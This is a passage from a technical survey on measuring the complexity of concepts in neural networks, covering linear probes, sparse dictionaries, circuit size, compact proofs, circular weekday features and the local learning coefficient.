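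Researchers still use this method on language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies an online code that updates the probe after every ten examples. The result still depends on the probe's design and learning algorithm, just as a program's length depends on the language it is written in.

### A score for 10,000 features

Fel and colleagues used V-information to measure the 10,000 dictionary features of their ResNet50, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each feature z, they measured how well a linear probe could predict its value from every layer f₁, …, f_n, using 20,000 test photographs, and defined

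K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z),

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ = 1 to n. (This K has nothing to do with Kolmogorov complexity.) With linear probes and a fixed Gaussian error, each term is the variance of z times R². The values are scaled so that the variance is usually about 1, and in practice K fell between 0 and 1. A feature that a probe can read perfectly at every layer has a K of 0. One that it can read only at the last of ten layers has an average information of 0.1 and a K of 0.9.

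A high K therefore means a complex feature. Just after the definition, Fel and colleagues say that a higher score means a more accessible feature, but this is true of the averaged information, not of K. Their appendix states the direction correctly.

Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 that covered the range of the complexity measure K. The simple features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Those of medium complexity included low image quality, trademarks and parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people. The most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. Fel and colleagues note that networks are known to have trouble with thread-like shapes.

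Complex features also tended to appear later in training. Fel and colleagues took the features of the finished network and tested how well linear probes could read them from the last layer before the output at earlier stages of training. The correlation between K and how late a feature became readable was close to 0.5. The definition of K does not guarantee this correlation, because K only compares layers of the finished network.

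The next finding is less independent of the definition. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block adds the result of its own computation to its input:

f_{ℓ+1}(x) = f_ℓ(x) + g_ℓ(f_ℓ(x)).

The first term, the *residual connection*, passes earlier results along unchanged. For the 100 simplest features, the activations on this path after the third block already carried nearly all the information about the feature's final value. Fel and colleagues describe these features as "teleported" to the end. For the 100 most complex, both terms built up the feature gradually. Fel and colleagues call the result expected. A feature gets a low K by being readable in early layers, so its early activations should resemble its final value.

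Fel and colleagues also compared complexity with importance. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features, and a feature's importance is the average size of its contribution to that sum, ignoring sign. After the first pass through the training data, important features were no simpler than others. By the end of training, after 90 passes, the important ones were mostly simple. The complex features still mattered as a group, since accuracy fell noticeably as more of them were removed. They were also less redundant, and adding noise to the photograph changed their values more, which resembles the average sensitivity of a Boolean rule.

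Surprisingly, the average K of the top 1% of features by importance fell during training, while the average K of all features rose early and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers, and suggest that the network develops shorter computations for the features it relies on most.

The trend has other possible explanations. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of features at each stage, so they compared groups of features. Simple features may have displaced complex ones at the top without any single feature becoming simpler. They also point out that common features tend to score as more important, so frequency may explain part of the trend.

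### What K assumes

Using K assumes that each layer presents the feature in the best possible form for a linear probe. Under that assumption, failing to read the feature at layer ℓ means that ℓ layers of computation aren't enough to produce it. If a layer carries the feature in some other form, the probe underestimates the available information and K overestimates the complexity. Suppose a network passes g and t through its first two layers unchanged and computes grue only in the third. A linear probe can't read grue from the first two layers, although one hidden layer would have been enough to compute it.

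Fel and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable, because training pushes a network to make its classes linearly separable. But they concede that it clearly fails early in training, which affects the sedimentation result. A falling K could mean that the network has shortened a computation, or only that its layers have become better suited to linear probes.

K also depends on the number of layers in the network, because it is an average over them. Take a two-layer network in which grue is unreadable at the first layer and perfectly readable at the second, so that its K is 0.5 (with the variance scaled to 1). If we add eight layers that only copy their input, K falls to 0.1, even though the network computes the same rule in the same way. K can rank the features of one network, but comparing scores between networks with different designs would require some correction for depth. Fel and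 colleagues studied only one network.

### Readability in language models

In language models, a concept that is readable in one layer can become unreadable in a later one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Bürger and colleagues in 2024, who recorded activations while a model processed true and false statements. A linear probe could separate the two well in early to middle layers, but in later layers the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable. An average over layers can't distinguish such a concept from one that appears late and stays readable, or show when the model finished computing it. Fel and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing features from the last layer before the output, where they are all readable almost by construction.

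Other variables become readable gradually across the layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a separate linear probe at each layer of Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens (words or pieces of words) remained in its answer. The error was high in the early layers, fell mainly through the middle third, and levelled off at around 80 tokens. A probe that read all the layers together did better than any single-layer probe, so no single layer contained all the linearly readable information. An earlier study of output length found the most informative layers elsewhere, and *How Much is Left?* cautions that their location depends on the setup.

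*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) comes closer to K. It passes each layer's activations through the model's own final step, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. At each layer ℓ it compares the average penalty for an answer y with and without the question x:

I_ℓ(x → y) = H_ℓ(y|∅) − H_ℓ(y|x).

The method then combines the results across layers. It doesn't involve training a probe, so there is no risk of a probe learning the task by itself. But the final step predicts tokens, so the method measures support for a particular answer, not how easily an arbitrary concept such as grue can be read out. It is meant to estimate how reliable an answer is. The scale of the combined score varies between questions and models, so *Beyond Surface Statistics* normalizes the score among the candidate answers to each question.

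Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, objects that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning. He compares the R² of a probe with a *floor*, the R² that a stated set of simple inputs already allows, and a *ceiling*, the highest R² that the full input allows. The normalized score is

(probe R² − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated studies into one estimate. A probe estimated how precise the studies were as a group, which depends on how much their true effects differ, a quantity the network has to infer. When he changed the mixture of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalized score went from 0.78 to 0.82. The network was therefore recovering about the same share of the available information as before, and R² fell because the data had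 become less informative, not because the network's representation had got worse.

Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, which had reported that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, the truth of statements, and the demographics of their users. Using a floor computed from the input text alone, he found that some of these claims hold, while the text largely explains others.

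Garg subtracts the floor, meaning what simple inputs reveal, because he wants to know what the model has computed. To measure a concept's complexity, we should instead count a high floor as evidence that it is simple, since anyone can read such a concept from the input. Both purposes require the ceiling. Without it, a variable that is unpredictable because the input hardly reveals it would look complex.

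### Size in the representation is not use

A probe predicts a concept from a network's activations. We can also predict the activations from the concept and calculate how much of their variance it explains, but this is not necessarily a reliable guide to the concept's role in the network.

A linear probe can read a concept perfectly from a layer even when the concept explains little of the layer's variance. Suppose a network has one output for green (g) and one for grue (r), and a layer of ten neurons, nine of which copy g while the tenth copies r. If half of the stones are late, g and r are independent. A linear probe reads both perfectly, but g explains 90% of the layer's variance and r only 10%. We could then divide the tenth neuron's activation by ten and multiply its outgoing weight by ten. Every output would stay the same, but r's share of the variance would fall to about 0.1%.

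Lampinen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the network that had learned a copied bit and the parity of four others equally well. A later paper discussing these results, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy copied bit accounted for over 50% of the variance in the next-to-last layer and the hard parity output for around 5%.

The network used parity despite its small share. For each output, Lampinen and colleagues found the average difference in activations between cases where the answer was 1 and cases where it was 0. Adding or subtracting enough of this difference flipped that output in every case, and the other output stayed the same unless the amount was extremely large. Flipping parity took a smaller change than flipping the copied bit, because the activations for parity's two values were closer together.

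Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the network parity first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear function in many ways. It may represent parity through various intermediate combinations of the four inputs, and a regression on the final parity value misses most of these. When the researchers taught parity first and counted any pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of cases also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

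A feature that accounts for a large share of the variance in a network's representations isn't reliably a simple one. In ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of single objects, shape accounted for most of the variance, although colour was the easiest to learn. In small networks trained with dropout and the popular training algorithm Adam, the harder feature accounted for slightly more variance by the end of training. In transformers, features that had to be reported earlier in the output tended to account for more variance.

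These differences can mislead anyone who simplifies a network to study it. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still got the copied bit right every time, but its parity answers were no better than chance until they kept at least four. In *Representation biases*, networks trained on several hard tasks sometimes looked more like networks trained on easy tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

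Lampinen and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, because they are trained to minimize the squared error in reconstructing activations, and capturing high-variance features reduces that error most. Fel and colleagues also chose their dictionary to minimize reconstruction error, so it may contain too few complex features. Any such omission can't have affected many of the network's predictions, since the reconstructed activations led to the same prediction more than 99% of the time, but it could affect a count of the network's complex features.

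*Representation biases* ends its examples with homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A network that worked this way could use a concept at every step while its activations looked like noise to anyone without the key. A linear probe would find nothing until the network decrypted the result. K would then be close to 1, even if the network had only copied a single bit.

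## The length of an explanation of the network

A network that copied a bit in encrypted form and decrypted it at the end would look complex under any probe, but someone with the key could explain it in one sentence. This suggests measuring a network's complexity by the length of the shortest adequate explanation of how it works. The explanation can be a list of features, a diagram of the parts that perform a task, or a proof about the network's behaviour, as long as we can count its length.

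Most explanations of networks are only approximately right, so the count has two parts, like the cost of a rule in Marty and colleagues' theory:

total length = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors.

Suppose a network computes grue and sorts 1,000 emeralds, of which 100 are late. The explanation "it outputs g" has one literal but is wrong about every late stone, and listing those 100 errors takes about 464 bits. The full formula for grue has three more literals but no errors, so the total length of the explanation and its corrections is far shorter.

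The length of an explanation has to be reported together with its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches the network. An empty explanation has a length of zero, and a printout of all the weights makes no errors, so neither measure means much alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the same intermediate steps. For the network that computes (g XOR t) XOR t, the explanation "it outputs g" is only behaviourally faithful.

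### The cost of describing one input's activations

If a layer has 768 neurons and a dictionary of 16,384 features, and 32 features are active for a given input, we can describe the layer's activations by listing the active features and their values. There are C(16,384, 32) ways to choose the features, so identifying them takes about 330 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. Their values, at 8 bits each, take another 256 bits. Sending the 768 neuron activations directly at the same precision would take 6,144 bits, so the dictionary seems to shorten the description more than tenfold.

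But the person who receives the description also needs the dictionary, which has 16,384 × 768 numbers and takes about 101 million bits. That adds about 101 bits per input when spread over a million inputs. The features reproduce the activations only approximately, so the description also needs a correction for each neuron. If the features leave 7% of the variance unexplained and the errors follow a bell curve, each correction takes about 1.9 bits less than the neuron's full value would.

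| Part of the description | Bits per input |
|---|---|
| which 32 features are active | 330 |
| their values | 256 |
| share of the dictionary, over a million inputs | 101 |
| corrections to all 768 neurons | 4,671 |
| total | 5,358 |

The total is only 13% below 6,144. Nearly all of the apparent reduction came from leaving the errors uncorrected, which is reasonable only if the network doesn't use what the dictionary misses.

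Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, handle this by fixing a tolerance in advance. They compare only dictionaries whose error is within it, and prefer the one with the shortest description. The error can be the difference between the original and reconstructed activations, or the damage to the network's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original. For a dictionary of D features with L₀ active at a time and B bits per value, they give an upper bound on the cost of one input, leaving out the dictionary itself:

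description length ≤ L₀ (B + log₂ D).

In the example above, the bound is 32 × (8 + 14) = 704 bits. It exceeds 586 bits because it includes bits that specify the order in which the active features are listed, and the receiver doesn't need that order.

### Why neither the sparsest nor the smallest dictionary wins

Researchers usually train dictionaries to keep the number of active features low. A larger dictionary makes that easier, since it can hold more specialized features, but each active feature then takes more bits to name. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A published dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 of them active on average, takes 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 neurons directly takes 5,376. A dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens would only ever have one feature active. Ayonrinde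 and colleagues calculate that it would take 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits for naming the feature. Their own formula adds the two, which gives 2,006. The published dictionary still needs the fewest bits, though by a much smaller margin, and it has the advantage of being allowed some error, while the other two methods are exact.

They also trained dictionaries of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error, and counted the bits in each description. The smallest dictionaries needed many active features, which looked like dots or fragments of digits. The largest needed few, but these resembled whole digits memorized from the data. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, but handwritten digits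 have an unusually clear right answer in pen strokes, and nobody has such an answer for the inside of a language model.

Counting bits can also help to decide when to split one feature into several. Suppose a dictionary has two yes-or-no features, "green" and "late", each present in half of the stones and independent of the other. Describing a stone takes 1 bit for each feature, 2 in all, and on average one feature is active. We could instead use three features that never occur together: "green and early", "blue and late", and "green and late". This dictionary is sparser, with only 0.75 features active on average, but each feature is present in a quarter of the stones and takes 0.81 bits, which makes 2.43 in all. If "green" and "late" were instead both present or both absent in 90% of stones, the three features would take 1.57 bits in all, fewer than the original two. Choosing the sparser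 dictionary would mean splitting in both cases.

However, this score doesn't rank individual concepts by complexity. A yes-or-no feature takes 0.08 bits per case to describe if it is active in 1% of cases and 1 bit if it is active in half of them, no matter how much computation it requires. An intricate feature for insect legs could therefore take fewer bits than a simple one for sky.

A short description is not always an explanation. Someone with a copy of GPT-2 can compute every activation exactly from the text alone, at about 16 bits per token, but would learn nothing about how the model works. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require *independent additivity*, which means that a reader must be able to understand each feature separately and then add up the results. This requirement excludes the text as an explanation, but it also means that description length is no longer the only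 criterion.

### The size of a circuit

A dictionary describes activations but not how the network computes them. To explain the computation, researchers look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can perform a task without the rest. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes its role easier to trace.

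Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons or similar small units, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. To find the smallest circuit for a task, they attached an adjustable number to every node. If the number is negative, the node's activation is fixed at its average over the training text, so it carries no information about the input. Training then adjusted these numbers to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

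The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers its type. A later *attention head*, a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and then copies its type. A circuit for deciding whether to close one list bracket or two has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did make those mistakes, and so did ordinary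 models of similar ability. This successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

The counts make the method look somewhat better than it is. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits by hand for their apparent simplicity, spent about a day on each, and removed leftover nodes themselves. The components in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the description leaves out have another 1,217. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

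A circuit's size also depends on the test cases used for pruning. For example, the earlier network computes grue with one hidden neuron for "green and early" and another for "blue and late". It has 5 nodes, including the two inputs and the output, and 6 edges. If we prune it using only early stones, t is always 0 and the second hidden neuron never turns on, so freezing both at their averages doesn't change the output. The remaining circuit has 3 nodes and 2 edges and computes green.

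*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the idea to single weights, using models including one of OpenAI's sparse models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model. Explaining a weight once could be shorter than explaining it again for each task, although the same weight can play different roles in different circuits.

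### The length of a proof

A correct explanation of a network should help someone prove what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. For each transformer, they looked for a proof that its accuracy over all possible inputs is at least a certain value. A proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights can't overstate the accuracy with a record of that calculation for one model. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

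The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter ones use facts about the mechanism. The models have a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer and then copies what it attends to. Because of the way the model's parts combine, the medium-length proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also use the fact that the preference for large numbers hardly depends on which number comes last.

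| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| use the whole explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| the same, without a trick for adding up errors | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

All four rows describe the same models, whose true accuracy is 99.92%. The guaranteed accuracy drops because a shorter proof leaves out more of the network and must allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves out. A proof therefore measures both the length of an explanation and its faithfulness, since omitting something important lowers the guaranteed accuracy. At a fixed length, the guarantee tended to be better for models that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly recommends using compact proofs to score explanations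 produced by other methods.

Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the work needed to check it, not the bits needed to state the method, so their measure is closer to a running time than to a description length. Running the network on every input therefore counts as the longest proof, even though the instruction to do so is very short.

The bigger problem is noise. Suppose a network computes grue correctly but also has thirty irrelevant inputs, each +1 or −1. It adds 0.01 times each of them to its result and answers "grue" if the total exceeds one half. The irrelevant inputs can shift the total by at most 0.3, so checking the four types of emerald proves that the network is always right. If the factor is 0.02, the shift can reach 0.6. The network is then wrong only when nearly all thirty inputs have the same sign, which happens in fewer than one case in a million. But a proof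 that assumes the worst shift every time can't guarantee a single correct answer. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with their transformers, where small errors in several matrices multiplied to give a useless bound. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, a long proof may reflect noise in the weights rather than a complicated concept.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

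Counting features assumes that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature with several dimensions *reducible* if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The colour bit and the time bit of our emeralds together form a reducible feature if the bits are independent, because they are then two separate features. A feature whose values lie on a circle is not reducible, because how far right a point lies limits how high it can be.

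Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary directions in GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, and found that in some groups the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, as do the months in others. They also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days after Monday. Moving the point on the circle to another day, with everything else in the layer set to its average, changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

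The circle spans two dimensions, but a dictionary trained for sparsity will probably use more than two directions for it. By the bound given earlier, two active features would take 2 × (8 + 14) = 44 bits, whereas a separate feature for each day takes 22, since only one is active at a time. Counting directions could therefore give seven concepts, or two, where a person would see one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that real dictionaries tend to mix the two solutions, with some directions covering small stretches of a curve and others overlapping redundantly. They argue that the curve or surface should be the unit of explanation. Separately trained dictionaries may divide the same curve in different places, which would explain some of the differences between them.

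The count also depends on whether the weekday circle is a continuous curve. Seven separate states need only log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, but a continuous angle needs more bits the more precisely we state it. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activations towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather had similar effects. Moving the activations halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They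 tested only weekdays, which are discrete anyway, so the result may differ for continuous concepts such as colour or temperature.

A circular arrangement of days or months doesn't show that a model does calendar arithmetic by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base ten to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for other tasks. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which showed that the model uses the circle to determine the starting day or month, but not how it adds. An explanation of the whole model is shorter because of this reuse, since it has to describe the adder only once, while describing a separate circuit for each task would repeat it every time.

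### Bits for a person and bits for the network

An explanation's length also depends on what its reader already knows. "It adds in base ten" is a short explanation for anyone who learned arithmetic at school. One proposal from informal writing on AI alignment is therefore to treat a claim of simplicity as a comparison between the number of bits a person needs to account for a certain level of performance and the number a network needs to achieve it.

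Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters and an average loss of 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose also that a 300-kilobyte manual explains the model in terms people can understand, and that predictions made using the manual have a loss of 2.5 nats per token. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.6 trillion bits, while the manual takes up only 2.4 million, so the model seems to be doing something much simpler than its size suggests. This comparison leaves out the manual's less accurate predictions, which are worse by 0.72 bits per token. Correcting them over a trillion tokens would take 720 billion bits. It would also be fairer to compare the manual with the smallest network that reaches a loss of 2.5, which might be far smaller than the original.

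The comparison assumes that a manual of some reasonable length exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of assumption *explanatory optimism*. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The assumption could fail if models rely on what they call alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. They argue that research on the mechanisms of networks can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they present it as a conjecture and don't argue for it. They also don't define the class of intelligences. If it contained only intelligences that people can understand, the conjecture would be trivially true.

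The evidence so far is thin and comes mostly from small models. The sparse circuits are encouraging, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may still be long, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people as much time and as many memory aids as they need.

### A long explanation or a poor vocabulary

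A short, faithful explanation puts an upper limit on a mechanism's complexity, but a long one doesn't show that the mechanism is complex, because its writer may have lacked the right words. An explanation's length depends on the vocabulary of the language it is written in, which is another case of the dependence on basic predicates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and on how precise the reader needs it to be.

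The definition of any new word counts towards the length. In the basis {g, t}, defining "grue" adds four literals and each use of it saves three, so the word lengthens an explanation that uses it once but shortens one that uses it twice. Whether a word shortens the explanation depends on everything the network does, so someone who studies one concept at a time can't tell.

For example, a researcher who knew only about circles might write separate explanations of Llama's arithmetic for months and weekdays, each with its own rotation and a long list of corrections. The explanation "add in base ten, then convert" is shorter and covers both.

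## The complexity of the solution in the weights

The length of an explanation depends on the vocabulary of the person who writes it. The weights contain everything a network has learned, including anything people have no words for, so researchers have also tried to measure the complexity of the mechanism in the weights, rather than that of the rule. Some measure how precisely the weights must match their trained values, and others measure how small a file can store them.

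### Why counting parameters fails

In classical statistics, the number of parameters is a common measure of how much information a fitted model captures. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) argues that this measure doesn't work for neural networks, because engineers can often remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. The parameter count also can't change during training. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora et al., 2024) separates a network's capacity, which grows with its size, from the complexity of what it has learned.

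Counting parameters doesn't measure a solution's complexity well, because many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies the colour bit g by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abg. It copies g perfectly if a and b are 1 and 1, or 2 and ½, or 10 and 0.1. The network has two parameters, but only their product affects the output. Other weights can vary freely only at some solutions. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. The number of parameters that matter therefore depends on which solution the network has learned.

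The size of the weights is no better as a measure of complexity. DeMoss and colleagues compare a network whose weights are all 10 with one whose weights are all 1. Both are clearly simple, although the first has weights ten times larger.

### How fast the volume shrinks

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* is a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same function. Lau and colleagues took their measure from it. Let L(w) be the loss, or average error, of a network with weights w, and let w* be a setting where the loss is at a local minimum. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

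V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that is often 1. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings near w* are almost as good, and the solution is simple.

With a single weight, the volume is the length of an interval. If the loss is w², it is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). That interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

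| Loss near the minimum | Volume within ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| u² + w² | πε | 1 |
| u², with w free between −1 and 1 | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

The exponent λ is also approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the good interval when the tolerance is halved. Picking out that interval from all the values between −1 and 1 takes log₂(2 / interval length) bits. With a tolerance of 0.0001, that is 6.6 bits for w² and 3.3 bits for w⁴. Halving the tolerance adds half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

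When the loss is a quadratic bowl in all d parameters, λ is d/2, so the parameter count is right apart from the factor of two. Each direction in which the loss is flat, or flatter than a quadratic bowl, can lower λ. But λ does not depend on how steep the bowl is. The interval of w within a given tolerance is ten times shorter for a loss of 100w² than for w², so specifying w takes 3.3 more bits at every tolerance, yet λ is 1/2 for both. At practical tolerances, the steepness may matter more than λ.

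Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible relabelling of the weights. This makes λ less dependent on language than the earlier measures, but the emerald example shows that some dependence remains.

### Green and grue with one weight

Suppose a network receives g and the time bit t, and its output is

g + w²(t − 2gt),

where w is its only adjustable weight and the network multiplies by it twice. For an early stone, the output is g whatever w is. For a late stone, the network outputs g if w = 0 and the opposite of g if w = 1. So w = 0 gives green and w = 1 gives grue.

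Half of the stones are late, and the loss is the average squared error. If the labels follow green, the error on a late stone is w², so the loss is w⁴/2 and λ = 1/4. If they follow grue, the error on a late stone is 1 − w², so the loss near w = 1 is about 2(1 − w)² and λ = 1/2. Green has the smaller λ, so it is the simpler solution for this network.

If we connect the input to the grue bit r instead of g, the two values swap. If the network multiplies by w only once, both solutions have a λ of 1/2. So λ is still subject to Goodman's symmetry, but it makes the choice of basis a fact about the network's wiring, which an examiner can inspect.

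λ depends just as much on the data. If all the stones are early, the loss doesn't depend on w, so the volume of good settings never shrinks and λ is zero for both green and grue. A network that started at w = 1 would stay there and sort late stones by grue, but it would have the same λ on the training data as a network that had learned green.

### From volume to description length

A Bayesian learner gives every weight setting some belief in advance and then multiplies it by how well that setting predicts n training examples. Let Z be the total of these products over the settings near w*. The quantity −log Z is called the *free energy*, and for large n,

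−log Z ≈ n L_n(w*) + λ log n,

where L_n is the average loss on the n examples, measured in nats. The learner prefers the region with the lowest free energy.

We can read the right-hand side as the length of a two-part message. The first part gives the labels, using the network's predictions to shorten them, and the second gives the weights. With n examples, an extra loss of 1/n per example lengthens the message by only about one nat in total, so there is no point in stating the weights more precisely than this tolerance requires. Stating them that precisely takes about λ log n nats. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-part code of this length exists, apart from smaller terms, provided that the examples are independent and some setting of the weights matches the source of the data exactly.

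This is the same trade-off as in Marty and colleagues' theory, except that the information needed to state the rule now grows slowly with the amount of data. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 nats per example higher than an accurate one, but its λ is lower by 10. The learner switches to the accurate solution when 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) worry that before such a switch, the learner may adopt a simple solution that its designers didn't intend, even though the intended one fits the data better.

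If two solutions fit equally well, the first terms cancel and the solution with the smaller λ is favoured. *Patterning* (2026) gives this as a reason for using λ. The odds in favour of the simpler solution grow like n raised to the difference in λ, so with a difference of 1/4, ten thousand examples multiply the odds by ten. For the learner who counted literals, by contrast, the odds stayed at 8 to 1 however many early emeralds it saw. λ doesn't distinguish the concepts in the one-weight network, where it is zero for both on early stones. In a larger network, the weights that handle late stones might also affect early ones, and then λ could be smaller for one of the concepts.

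All of this applies to a Bayesian learner, but engineers don't train networks that way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't necessarily find the weights that are most probable under Bayes' theorem. They rely on experiments in which the theory has still been a useful guide.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings near the trained ones, choosing each setting w with a probability proportional to

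exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

with β = 1/log n. If the loss hardly rises when the weights wander, the estimate is low. To collect the samples, a program repeatedly takes a small training step on a random batch of data, pulls the weights slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise.

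The formula gives the right answers in one dimension. If we ignore the pull, the average extra loss is 1/(2nβ) for a loss of w² and 1/(4nβ) for a loss of w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4.

Lau and colleagues also tested the λ estimator on deep linear networks, which have many layers but only multiply and add. The true λ is known for these networks, and the estimates were close to it for networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for ResNet18, an image classifier. Larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum each gave ResNet18 a lower estimate and a higher test accuracy, even though the training loss had reached zero in most cases. These estimates describe the whole network, so we can't use them to tell which of the classifier's concepts became simpler.

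The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum, but a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. If the sampled settings have a lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative. Urdshals and colleagues add that the proofs about the sampling method rely on conditions that don't hold for all neural networks, and that the estimate changes with β although in theory it shouldn't. The theoretically recommended β made their sampling unstable, so they used another value.

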